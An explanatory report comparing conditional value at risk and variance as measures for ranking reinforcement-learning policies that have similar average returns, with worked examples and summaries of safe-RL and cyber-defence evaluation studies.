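# Conditional value at risk and variance for comparing learned policies with similar average performance

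## What is measured when a policy is evaluated

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean. Each condenses a probability distribution into one number. Two learned policies can earn the same average reward in simulation even though one fails badly in a small share of runs, and either measure can reveal this difference. CVaR comes from finance, where it describes the size of rare large losses, while variance is much older and is used throughout statistics.

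### Policies, episodes, returns and costs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a walking robot, the situation might be the angles and speeds of its joints, and the action might be the force that each motor applies. Researchers often train and test such policies in a simulator, where falls can't damage a real robot.

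An episode is one complete simulated run of a fixed policy, from the starting situation until the task ends or the time runs out. At each step the simulator issues a reward, a number that is higher when the step went better. The return R is the total reward of the episode. If the episode has T steps, then

R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T−1₎

and a higher return is better. Many safety tasks keep a second total for what is unwanted, such as collisions. This is the cost C, the sum of a non-negative number c for each step, and a lower cost is better. In the simulated tasks that Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A running robot there incurs a cost of one at every step on which it exceeds a speed threshold, and the budget for the whole episode is 25. A robot that speeds for 40 steps therefore has a cost of 40 and is over budget,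 however well it ran otherwise.

These totals are plain sums, whereas training algorithms often use discounted sums, in which later rewards and costs count for less. Tetteh and Fleming train with discounted quantities and evaluate with undiscounted ones, so figures from a training log and an evaluation may measure different things even when they have the same name.

Running the same policy twice usually gives different returns. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, list three possible sources of randomness in a simulator: the starting conditions, the way the situation changes after an action, and parameters such as the friction of an object. The policy may also choose its actions partly at random. Their central observation is that the simulator's complexity doesn't matter for the statistics, because each episode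 ends in a single number and the simulator can be treated as a way of drawing those numbers at random.

A policy's outcome distribution is the set of probabilities of all the returns (or costs) that the policy can produce in an episode. Retraining with a different training seed, the random number that fixes a training run, produces a different policy with its own outcome distribution. The measures defined below describe variation between the episodes of one fixed policy, not variation between training runs.

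### Two policies with a mean of 90

This report uses two invented policies as its worked example throughout. Their outcome distributions are known exactly, which is never true of a real learned policy because an evaluator sees only a limited number of episodes.

- Policy A returns 60 in half of its episodes and 120 in the other half.
- Policy B returns 94 in 95% of its episodes and 14 in the remaining 5%.

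A could be a delivery robot that takes a slow or fast route depending on traffic, and B could be one that almost always arrives on time but drops its load in one run out of twenty.

The mean, or expected value, weights each outcome by its probability. For A it is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 120 = 90. For B it is 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 14 = 89.3 + 0.7 = 90, so comparing average returns would not distinguish the two policies.

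The variance is

Var(R) = E[(R − E[R])²]

where E stands for the expected value. Both of A's returns lie 30 away from the mean, so its variance is 30² = 900. B's usual return lies 4 above the mean and its bad return 76 below, so its variance is 0.95 × 4² + 0.05 × 76² = 15.2 + 288.8 = 304. Because variance is in squared units, people often report its square root, the standard deviation, which is 30 for A and about 17.4 for B. The formula is the same for returns and costs. It has no worst side, since an outcome 30 above the mean adds exactly as much as an outcome 30 below it.

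*Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) distinguishes deviation measures from risk measures. A deviation measure, such as the standard deviation, describes how wide a distribution is, while a risk measure, such as CVaR, describes where the outcomes lie relative to zero. Adding 10 points to every return of policy B would improve every episode and raise CVaR by 10, but the variance would still be 304.

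### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The tail fraction α is the share of all episodes, counted from the worst, that makes up the tail. With α = 10%, the tail is the worst tenth of episodes. The worst episodes are those with the lowest returns or, if the policy is evaluated on costs, the highest costs.

Both tail measures rest on quantiles. Let q(u) be the smallest value x such that an outcome of x or less has probability at least u. If one lined up all the possible outcomes from lowest to highest, giving each a length equal to its probability, q(u) would be the outcome found at position u along the line. The value at risk (VaR) is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction α:

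- for returns, VaR_α(R) = q(α);
- for costs, VaR_α(C) = q(1 − α).

At α = 10%, the VaR of policy A is 60. The VaR of policy B is 94, its ordinary good result, because its bad episodes make up only the worst 5%. B's bad return could fall from 14 to −500 without changing its VaR at 10%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall* that VaR gives the smallest loss in the worst cases, while most people who worry about those cases would rather know the average loss in them.

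That average is the conditional value at risk. To calculate it, one averages the quantiles over the whole tail and not just at its edge:

- for returns, CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α;
- for costs, CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

For policy A, the lowest tenth of returns are all 60, so the CVaR at 10% is 60. For policy B, half of the lowest tenth are 14 and half are 94, so the CVaR at 10% is (0.05 × 14 + 0.05 × 94) / 0.10 = 54.

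| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 60 or 120, equally likely | 94 (95%) or 14 (5%) |
| Mean | 90 | 90 |
| Variance | 900 | 304 |
| Standard deviation | 30 | 17.4 |
| VaR at 10% | 60 | 94 |
| CVaR at 10% | 60 | 54 |

B has the smaller variance and also the worse CVaR.

Tetteh and Fleming give an example that applies the same definitions to cost. A policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, within the budget of 25. Its VaR at 10% is zero, but its CVaR at 10% is 100, four times the budget.

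Two differences in convention can confuse readers of the literature. The first is the meaning of α. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) uses a confidence level, commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and defines the tail as whatever lies beyond it. Sarykalin and colleagues do the same and call that level α. Here α always means the worst fraction, so "CVaR at the 90% level" in those papers is CVaR at α = 10%. Someone who put α = 0.9 into the formula above for policy B would average the worst nine-tenths of its episodes and get 89.6 instead of 54. Because 89.6 is close to the mean, the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

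The other difference is the sign. Finance papers usually report risk as a positive loss, so Acerbi and Tasche put a minus sign in front of the average of the worst returns. Under their convention, policy B would have an expected shortfall of −54. This report omits the minus sign, so a higher CVaR of returns is better, as with the return itself. The CVaR of costs needs no change of sign, and lower is better.

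### When many episodes have the same outcome

CVaR is often described as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the VaR, which is where the word "conditional" comes from. This description is correct for a continuous distribution, in which no single value has positive probability, but not for policy B. The VaR at 10% is 94 and B never returns more than 94, so the average of all returns at or below the VaR is the mean, 90. The correct average of the worst 10% is 54.

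Averaging only the returns strictly below the VaR does not fix the error, because it gives 14, the average of the worst 5% of returns rather than the worst 10%. In 100 typical episodes, policy B returns 14 five times and 94 ninety-five times. The ten worst episodes are therefore the five failures and any five of the ordinary episodes.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, describe this step as splitting an atom, which is a single value with positive probability. Only the part of the atom at the VaR that is needed to fill the tail is counted. CVaR is then a weighted average of the VaR and the mean of the outcomes strictly worse than it. For policy B at 10%, the two weights are one half each, and 0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 14 = 54. The atom can also be a single scenario. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example with six equally likely losses and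 a tail of five-twelfths, or two and a half scenarios. The two largest losses get a weight of 2/5 each and the third largest gets 1/5.

In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) write the correction as an explicit formula. In the notation used here, with v for the VaR of the returns, it is

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) × ( E[R; R ≤ v] + v × (α − P(R ≤ v)) )

where E[R; R ≤ v] is the expected value of R with all returns above v counted as zero. For policy B the first term is 90 and the second is 94 × (0.1 − 1) = −84.6. Their sum is 5.4, and dividing by 0.1 gives 54. The second term removes the surplus ordinary episodes that the shorthand lets in. For a continuous distribution it is zero.

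Acerbi and Tasche also prove that the measure defined this way changes continuously with α, while the shorthand can jump, as it does by a large amount for Policy B.

| Tail fraction α | CVaR of policy B | Average of all returns at or below the VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 14 |
| 6% | 27.3 | 90 |
| 10% | 54 | 90 |
| 20% | 74 | 90 |
| 100% | 90 | 90 |

Widening the tail from 5% to 6% changes the shorthand's assessment of B from the worst possible to no criticism at all. At exactly 5%, any value from 14 to 94 could serve as the edge of the tail. The definition of q(u) above gives 14, while other authors use 94. This choice affects the VaR but not the CVaR.

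Repeated outcomes are common in simulated tasks because costs are often counts of violations, and some tasks record only success or failure. Suppose a failed episode costs 1, a successful one costs 0, and a policy fails 5% of the time. Its CVaR at 10% is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, but the shorthand gives 0.05, which is the failure rate. The same error is easy to make in code, since a filter that keeps every return at or below a threshold keeps all the ties. Sorting the episodes by return and averaging the lowest tenth avoids this.

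### CVaR as the result of a minimisation

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a second way to calculate CVaR, in their 1999 paper, that does not require the VaR beforehand. For costs it reads

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }

Here t is a trial threshold, and max(C − t, 0) is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds it. Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount. It also reduces the excess in every episode that costs more than t, so the second term falls by the same amount multiplied by P(C > t) / α. The total therefore falls while more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than t, and rises once fewer than α do. The minimum is at the edge of the tail, so the VaR is a value of t that minimizes the total. The minimum total is the VaR plus the average excess over it within the tail, which together equal the average cost within the tail.

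For returns, the formula becomes the maximum over t of t − E[max(t − R, 0)] / α. With policy B and α = 10%, a threshold of 90 gives 90 − 0.05 × 76 / 0.1 = 52, a threshold of 94 gives 94 − 0.05 × 80 / 0.1 = 54, and a threshold of 100 gives 0. The maximum is 54, at t = 94, and the tied returns needed no special handling. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved their formula only for distributions without atoms and left other distributions for a later paper. Acerbi and Tasche showed that the minimum in their formula equals the average of quantiles for any distribution with a finite mean.

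The formula is mainly used in optimisation. To find the decision with the lowest CVaR, one can minimise the formula over the decision and t together, instead of recalculating the tail for every candidate.

### From finance to reinforcement learning

In the 1990s value at risk (VaR) was the standard measure of risk at banks and among their regulators. Acerbi and Tasche date the problems with VaR to 1997, when Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath published *Thinking Coherently*. That paper and their *Coherent Measures of Risk*, published in 1999, set out axioms that any sensible measure of risk should satisfy. VaR violates one of them, sub-additivity, which requires that the risk of two holdings together be no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

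Acerbi and Tasche illustrate the violation with a pair of bonds. If each bond has a 3% chance of losing 100 and the two never fail together, then at α = 5% each has a VaR of zero, because it fails less than 5% of the time. The chance that one of them fails is 6%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. The CVaR is 60 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 120. The same arithmetic applies to an episode with two sources of cost, such as collisions and overheating, each of which could have a VaR of zero while their total does not.

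Averages of tail losses were already in use when Rockafellar and Uryasev published their formula, which made them practical to optimise. They list "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as other names for CVaR. The definitions behind these names sometimes differed when outcomes repeat, and the papers of 2001 and 2002 resolved the differences. Expected shortfall, as Acerbi and Tasche define it, is the same quantity as CVaR, as Rockafellar and Uryasev define it for general distributions, and it satisfies all the axioms for a coherent risk measure.

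The mathematics does not refer to money, and the 1999 paper already pointed to applications outside finance. In 2023, Vincent and colleagues described VaR and CVaR as long established for portfolios and more recently adopted in robot control. For reinforcement learning, Tetteh and Fleming cite work by Tamar and colleagues from 2015 and by Chow and colleagues from 2018 that uses CVaR as a risk criterion. They also cite later algorithms that try to keep the CVaR of the accumulated cost below a limit during training.

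Much of this work uses CVaR to train policies, and the CVaR used in training often differs from the one defined above. A training algorithm may estimate the tail of the discounted future cost, given the current situation and action, whereas an evaluation uses the tail of the total cost over complete episodes of the finished policy. Tetteh and Fleming warn that the two are related but not interchangeable, so a policy trained to keep its CVaR low must still be checked for a low CVaR in episodes run after training.

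## How policies with similar averages have differed in their worst episodes

Evaluations of safe reinforcement learning usually report a policy's mean return and mean cost. A few studies have also measured the worst episodes of the same policies. They show how much these episodes can differ from the average, and how often the average alone would have been enough to compare the policies.

### Navigation tasks with a cost budget

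Tetteh and Fleming tested five algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. In PointGoal1, a small robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot has to press the correct buttons. All five algorithms are designed to keep the mean cost per episode within a limit of 25. Those with "Lag" (short for Lagrangian) in their names subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and raise the penalty while the mean cost is over the limit.

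After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy for 100 episodes, with a new random layout every time, and took the average cost of the ten most costly episodes as the CVaR at 10%. They trained most of the algorithms three times with different seeds and averaged the results. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it, because the mean cost is 0.1 times the CVaR plus 0.9 times the average cost of the other episodes.

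| Task | Algorithm | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% | Average cost of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
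| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

On PointGoal1, TRPO-Lag, SAC-Lag and FOCOPS earned almost the same return, between 25.4 and 25.7. Their CVaRs ranged from 110 to 134, four to five times the budget. Their mean costs of 47 to 52 were already about twice the budget, so an evaluator would hardly have needed CVaR to reject them. Mean cost and CVaR also ranked the three algorithms in the same order. CVaR does show how severe the worst episodes were. FOCOPS had a mean cost only 5 higher than TRPO-Lag's, but the average cost of its worst episodes was 24 higher.

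CPO is the only algorithm in the table whose high-cost episodes were not apparent from its mean cost. That mean, 19, is within the budget, but the average cost was about 6 in nine-tenths of its episodes and 139 in the rest. Its return of 2.9 would have raised doubts anyway, because the best algorithms had returns above 25.

Other rows show that mean cost can be a poor guide to tail cost. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS had similar mean costs (55 and 52) but CVaRs of 229 and 134. On PointGoal2, SAC-Lag had a much lower mean cost than TRPO-Lag but a much higher CVaR, although SAC-Lag's figures come from a single training run. On PointButton1, TRPO-Lag had a lower mean cost than FOCOPS but a higher CVaR. The policies in each pair also had different returns, so none of these comparisons is between equally capable policies.

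### Where training could control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget by constraining the policies more strictly. They used four approaches in a total of 38 training runs:

- switching to avoidance in situations that the algorithm predicts to be unsafe;
- telling the policy how much of its cost budget is left;
- adjusting the penalty according to the CVaR of the last ten training episodes, or according to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation;
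- penalising each action according to the tail of its predicted future cost.

None of these worked on the navigation tasks. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130.

Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, penalises actions with a high predicted tail cost. While collecting training data, it also favours actions that look good under optimistic estimates of reward and cost. They compared it with SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag on four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks. In the locomotion tasks, a robot has to run without exceeding a speed threshold. Four of the eight tasks appear below.

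| Task | Algorithm | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| | SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| | PPO-Lag | 0.6 | 49 | 396 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | 4.6 | 58 | 358 |
| | SAC-Lag | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| | PPO-Lag | 5.5 | 90 | 297 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| | SAC-Lag | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
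| | PPO-Lag | 3,146 | 548 | 581 |
| Ant (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | SAC-Lag | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| | PPO-Lag | 171 | 4.1 | 15 |

In PointPush1, the robot has to push a box to a goal. OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20, within the budget, and a CVaR of 204, eight times the budget. The worst tenth of episodes therefore contributed about 20.4 to the mean, which is all of it after allowing for rounding, so the policies incurred almost no cost in the other nine-tenths. They also achieved almost nothing, with an average return of about zero. Tetteh and Fleming look at return and tail cost together because a policy can reduce its cost by no longer doing the task.

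On PointGoal2, OQ-SAC and PPO-Lag earned fairly similar returns (4.6 and 5.5). OQ-SAC looks safer by mean cost (58 against 90) but less safe by CVaR (358 against 297). Its return varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so even this match in returns is approximate.

Results were much better on locomotion. On HalfCheetah, where the robot is a two-legged runner, OQ-SAC earned a high return with a CVaR of zero. So did WCSAC, an older algorithm that penalises an estimate of the tail cost, with a return of 2,756. Controlling the mean cost strictly enough also controlled the tail in this task. A variant of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean predicted cost instead of its tail earned 2,948 with a CVaR of zero, after twice as much training. SAC-Lag also reached a CVaR of zero in one training run when its internal target was a mean cost of 10 instead of 25, but its return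 was then only 1,693.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference lies in how often a policy can produce an episode that is both safe and successful. In 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on the running task HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, another running task, and it earned high returns in those episodes. On PointButton1, some episodes were both safe and successful, but only 7% were within budget. The explanation is plausible but untested. At least one method controlled the tail in every locomotion task, but none did in any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

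They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run of OQ-SAC for each setting:

| Hazards | Mean return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The mean return hardly changed with one, four and eight hazards, while the CVaR more than quadrupled. The share of safe episodes can also mislead. The policy for two hazards went over budget in only six episodes out of 100, compared with ten for the policy with one hazard, but its CVaR was almost three times as high. Its ten worst episodes had a total cost of 1,162. Four were within the budget of 25, so the six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177, compared with 40.9 for the ten unsafe episodes with one hazard.

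These results come from small samples. Each policy's CVaR is an average of ten episodes, and most of the main results average only three training runs. The CVaRs of the three OQ-SAC policies on PointPush1 averaged 204, with a standard deviation of 139. The finding that navigation policies had large tails is secure, since it appeared with every algorithm, but the exact size of a tail is much less certain.

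### A count over 175 policies

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, counted how often the problem occurs, which individual examples cannot show. They trained 175 policies, using seven algorithms on five tasks with five training seeds for each combination. One of the algorithms was their own BCPPO, which trains five separate predictors of future cost and discourages actions for which the predictions differ.

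Hou and colleagues replaced the tasks' own safety costs with an artificial one. Each step adds a small penalty for forceful actions, plus a penalty of 5 or 10 if the size of the policy's observation vector exceeds 15. The second penalty causes occasional cost spikes, so a policy can have an acceptable mean cost but a large tail. It does not represent the same physical danger in each task, and they describe it as a stress test. They measured cost per step, with limits of 0.65 for the three navigation tasks, about 0.016 for the Hopper running task and 3.4 for Ant.

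Of the 175 policies, 18 (about 10%) met the budget on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR at 5%. The share must be higher among policies that met the budget on mean cost, because the 175 also include policies that failed on both measures.

On the Push1 task, the five PPO-Lag policies had a mean cost of 0.435 per step, well below the limit of 0.65, but an average CVaR of 1.332, about twice the limit. WCSAC had a higher mean cost (0.608) and a lower CVaR (1.078), so the choice between the two depends on whether they are compared by mean cost or by CVaR.

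Most combinations of algorithm and task did not show this pattern, as Hou and colleagues say themselves. On Goal1, three algorithms with similar returns of 17.1 to 18.8 had very different costs:

| Algorithm on Goal1 | Mean return | Mean cost per step | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO | 17.10 | 0.021 | 0.053 |
| BCPPO | 17.37 | 0.123 | 0.173 |
| PPO-Lag | 18.75 | 1.461 | 2.013 |

The difference between these algorithms is not visible in their mean return, but ranking them by mean cost gives the same order as ranking them by CVaR, and the mean cost shows equally well that PPO-Lag is far over the limit.

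Hou and colleagues also trained versions of BCPPO with single components removed, for half as many steps. On Push1, removing the step that puts rewards and costs on a common scale lowered the mean cost from 0.290 to 0.171 but raised the CVaR from 0.515 to 0.934. A developer who checked only mean cost would have considered this an improvement. However, the standard deviation of the CVaR across the five training runs was 1.479, so one very bad run could account for most of the increase.

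The count of 18 is uncertain. Hou and colleagues ran each policy for 20 episodes, so the CVaR at 5% is the cost of the worst episode. One unlucky episode can add a policy to the count, and the count can easily miss a policy that fails less than once in 20 episodes.

### Earlier evidence from median performance

Chan, Fishman and colleagues already showed a difference between good typical performance and good worst-case performance in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). They compared five general-purpose algorithms on simulated robots such as HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker2d. They trained each algorithm 30 times on each task, kept the final policy from every training run, and ran each one 30 times for 1,000 steps.

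They then calculated the CVaR and the interquartile range of each fixed policy's returns. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so it describes the spread of ordinary episodes and leaves out the tails. They divided both measures by the algorithm's median performance, because algorithms with higher returns also tend to vary more. Finally, they ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks.

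SAC and TD3 had the best median performance but ranked relatively poorly on both measures. The ranks do not show how large the differences were. Because CVaR was divided by the median, a poor CVaR rank means that an algorithm's worst episodes were bad compared with its own typical episodes. They may still have been better than a weaker algorithm's typical episodes. For example, an algorithm with a median return of 10 and a CVaR of 9 would rank higher than one with a median of 100 and a CVaR of 60, although few people would prefer it.

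Chan and colleagues found a similar result across 60 Atari video games, where an algorithm called Rainbow had a significantly better median score than one called IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. Some of those measures describe training rather than the finished policy, so this result is less direct evidence about the worst episodes.

### Network defence, where the ranking reversed

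The closest real example of policies like A and B comes from computer security. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) studies how the reward used in training affects policies that defend a simulated company network of 13 computers. The attacker takes the shortest route to an important server. The standard reward in the simulator, MiniCAGE, combines many graded penalties. The alternatives were sparse rewards, which add or subtract a point only in a few clearly good or bad situations.

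Returns under different rewards are not comparable, so Bates and colleagues scored every policy by the number of computers compromised per step, including any that the defender restored within the same step. A lower score is better. They trained 25 policies with each reward and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes, far more than in the other studies.

| Reward used in training | Mean score | Average of the worst 5% |
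|---|---|---|
| Sparse, positive only | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse, positive and negative | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Standard MiniCAGE reward | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Sparse, negative only | 2.77 | 3.64 |

The first three means are close, and the positive-only reward has the lowest. In the worst 5%, the order of these three is reversed, and the standard reward is clearly ahead. Bates and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that suitable sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies, but this table does not support that conclusion for MiniCAGE.

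In the other simulator, Yawning Titan, the mean would have been enough to choose the reward with the least risk. Averaged over networks of 2 to 50 computers, the mean scores for five rewards were 2.00, 2.69, 6.21, 6.29 and 10.29. The averages of the worst 5% were, in the same order, 2.16, 2.87, 6.52, 6.60 and 10.90. Both measures rank the rewards identically, and each worst-5% average is close to its mean.

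The MiniCAGE result also depends on the score, which treats every computer alike. With the positive-only reward, the attacker gained privileged access to computers in the company's office network about 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 times under the standard reward. But the attacker disrupted the important server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. A score weighted mostly toward that server could rank the policies differently by the mean as well as by the tail.

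### How often the mean was enough

The counts below show how often mean cost and CVaR lead to the same verdict in the two studies with a cost budget. They use the published results for each combination of algorithm and task, averaged over training runs. One combination, SAC-Lag on PointGoal2, appears in both evaluations by Tetteh and Fleming.

| Study | Combinations | Both within budget | Both over budget | Mean within, CVaR over |
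|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming, five standard algorithms | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Tetteh and Fleming, comparison on eight tasks | 24 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| Hou and colleagues | 35 | 20 | 12 | 2 |

The verdicts exclude one combination in the last row, WCSAC on Hopper, because its rounded CVaR is too close to the limit to classify.

In the great majority of cases, checking a policy's mean cost against the budget gave the same result as checking its CVaR. Much of this agreement is automatic. The CVaR of costs is never lower than their mean, so a policy that fails on its mean also fails on CVaR, and the results can differ only for policies that pass on the mean. In the comparison on eight tasks, ten combinations passed on mean cost, and two of those failed on CVaR. In the results of Hou and colleagues, 23 passed on mean cost, and two or three of those failed on CVaR.

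Most of the policies with these hidden failures performed their tasks poorly. CPO earned a return of 2.9 on PointGoal1, and OQ-SAC and SAC-Lag earned about zero on PointPush1. On Push1, no algorithm in the study by Hou and colleagues earned an average return above 0.72. Mean return and mean cost alone would have given an evaluator reason to reject most of these policies.

The policy trained with one hazard is probably an exception. It earned a return of 27.9. Ninety of its 100 episodes had a cost of at most 25 and the other ten averaged 40.9, so its mean cost was at most 26.6 and probably well within the budget. Its CVaR, however, was 1.6 times the budget. A capable policy with an acceptable mean and an unacceptable tail should worry an evaluator most, but this example comes from a single training run.

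These frequencies do not carry over to other tasks. Hou and colleagues designed their cost to produce rare spikes, and Tetteh and Fleming chose navigation tasks with many hazards. In a task where costs build up steadily in every episode, the tail would stay closer to the mean, as it did in Yawning Titan.

The studies also don't show whether variance would have identified the same policies. Tetteh and Fleming, like Hou and colleagues, report standard deviations beside their averages, but these measure variation between training runs, not between the episodes of one policy.

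## Choosing between conditional value at risk, variance and other measures

Policies A and B have the same mean return, but which one ranks higher depends on the measure. B has the lower variance (304 against 900), while A has the better CVaR at 10% (60 against 54).

### How the ranking depends on the tail fraction

Even an evaluator who has settled on CVaR can arrive at either policy. For any α up to 50%, the worst episodes of A all return 60, so its CVaR is 60. For any α above 5%, the tail of B contains all of its failures and some ordinary episodes, so

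CVaR_α(B) = (0.05 × 14 + (α − 0.05) × 94) / α = 94 − 4/α

The two are equal when 94 − 4/α = 60, which gives α = 4/34, or about 11.8%. A is better when α is smaller than this, and B is better when it is larger.

| Tail fraction α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 14 | A |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | A |
| 11.8% | 60 | 60 | equal |
| 15% | 60 | 67.3 | B |
| 20% | 60 | 74 | B |
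| 50% | 60 | 86 | B |
| 75% | 80 | 88.7 | B |
| 100% | 90 | 90 | equal |

The reversal occurs because CVaR at a larger α averages the failures with more ordinary episodes. If a policy normally returns g but has a lower return b in a fraction p of its episodes, its CVaR for any α of at least p is g − (p/α)(g − b). B's failures return 80 points less than its ordinary episodes, which lowers its CVaR by the full 80 points at 5% but by only 8 points at 50%.

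An evaluator who picked α after seeing this table could justify either policy, since 10% and 15% both look reasonable. The evaluator should therefore fix α and write down the reason for it before running the comparison. Publishing the CVaR for a range of α is also good practice because readers can then see where the ranking changes, though they still need a reason to prefer values of α on one side of that point.

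### Deriving the tail fraction from the harm

There is no standard procedure for choosing between these measures. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) argues for a family of measures that includes conditional value at risk, but leaves open which member suits a given application. Its only suggestion is to learn the measure from how people judge risk in that application.

The return or cost, not α, should reflect how severe the harm is. Majumdar and Pavone assume costs are in money, and define risk as the deposit a certification agency would demand before letting a robot operate. If a dropped load does far more damage than B's return of 14 implies, changing α can't correct for it, because B's CVaR never falls below 14.

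The level α can express how rare a failure must be before it stops mattering. One way to choose α is to ask the people who bear the harm for a trade-off. Suppose a delivery robot normally returns 94 but returns 14 when it drops its load. An evaluator asks the delivery company how often the robot could drop its load before its bad episodes became as unacceptable as a worst return of 60. If the answer is a rate p, then 94 − 80p/α = 60, so α is about 2.35 times p. An answer of 2% gives an α of 4.7%, 4% gives 9.4%, and 6% gives 14.1%. B drops its load in 5% of episodes, so it ranks below A under the first two answers and above A under the third.

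People may find it easier to think about the worst of the next N runs. Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, use the expected worst of N random outcomes as a risk measure in training, and prove that it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions. The average tail fraction is 2/(N + 1), or 9.5% for N = 20. If we apply the measure to whole episodes, B scores higher than A over ten runs (61.9 against 60.1) but slightly lower over eleven (59.5 against 60.0). Over twenty runs B falls to 42.7, because it is then more likely than not to drop at least one load.

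### When variance and CVaR agree

If returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

CVaR_α(R) = μ − k σ

where k depends only on α. It is about 1.75 at 10%, 2.06 at 5% and 2.67 at 1%. Between two normal policies with the same mean, the one with the smaller variance therefore has the better CVaR at every α, and there is nothing to choose between the measures. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, make the same point about finance, where most measures of risk lead to the same decisions as variance when returns are jointly normal. The agreement also holds for any other shape of distribution, as long as the two policies share it and differ only in location and width.

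The formula can be badly misleading when the distribution doesn't have the shape it assumes. At the 10% level, it gives 37 for A and 59 for B, but the true values are 60 and 54, so it puts A and B in the wrong order.

A return that sums many small, loosely related rewards is often close to normally distributed. It usually isn't when a single event, such as a robot falling over or dropping its load, can change the total by a large amount. An evaluator most needs to know about the tail in tasks where this can happen.

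### What each measure leaves out

Using variance as a risk measure penalizes unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. For example, the mirror image of B returns 86 in 95% of episodes and 166 in the other 5%. It has the same mean (90) and variance (304) as B, but its rare episodes are unusually good rather than failures, so its CVaR at 10% is 86, compared with 54 for B.

CVaR depends only on the returns in the tail. Suppose policy C returns 60 in 10% of episodes, 90 in 80% and 120 in 10%. It has the same mean as A and the same CVaR at 10%, but A returns 60 in half of its episodes. Most people would choose C, and comparing variances leads to the same choice, since C's variance is 180 and A's is 900.

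CVaR can also hide differences within the tail because it averages over them. If B failed half as often but twice as badly, returning −66 in 2.5% of episodes and 94 in the rest, its mean would still be 90 and its CVaR at 10% would still be 54, but its variance would rise from 304 to 624. CVaR at 2.5% would show the change more clearly, falling from 14 to −66.

Luo (2024), in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk*, points out that algorithms that directly optimise CVaR learn little from most of the episodes they collect, because those episodes lie outside the tail.

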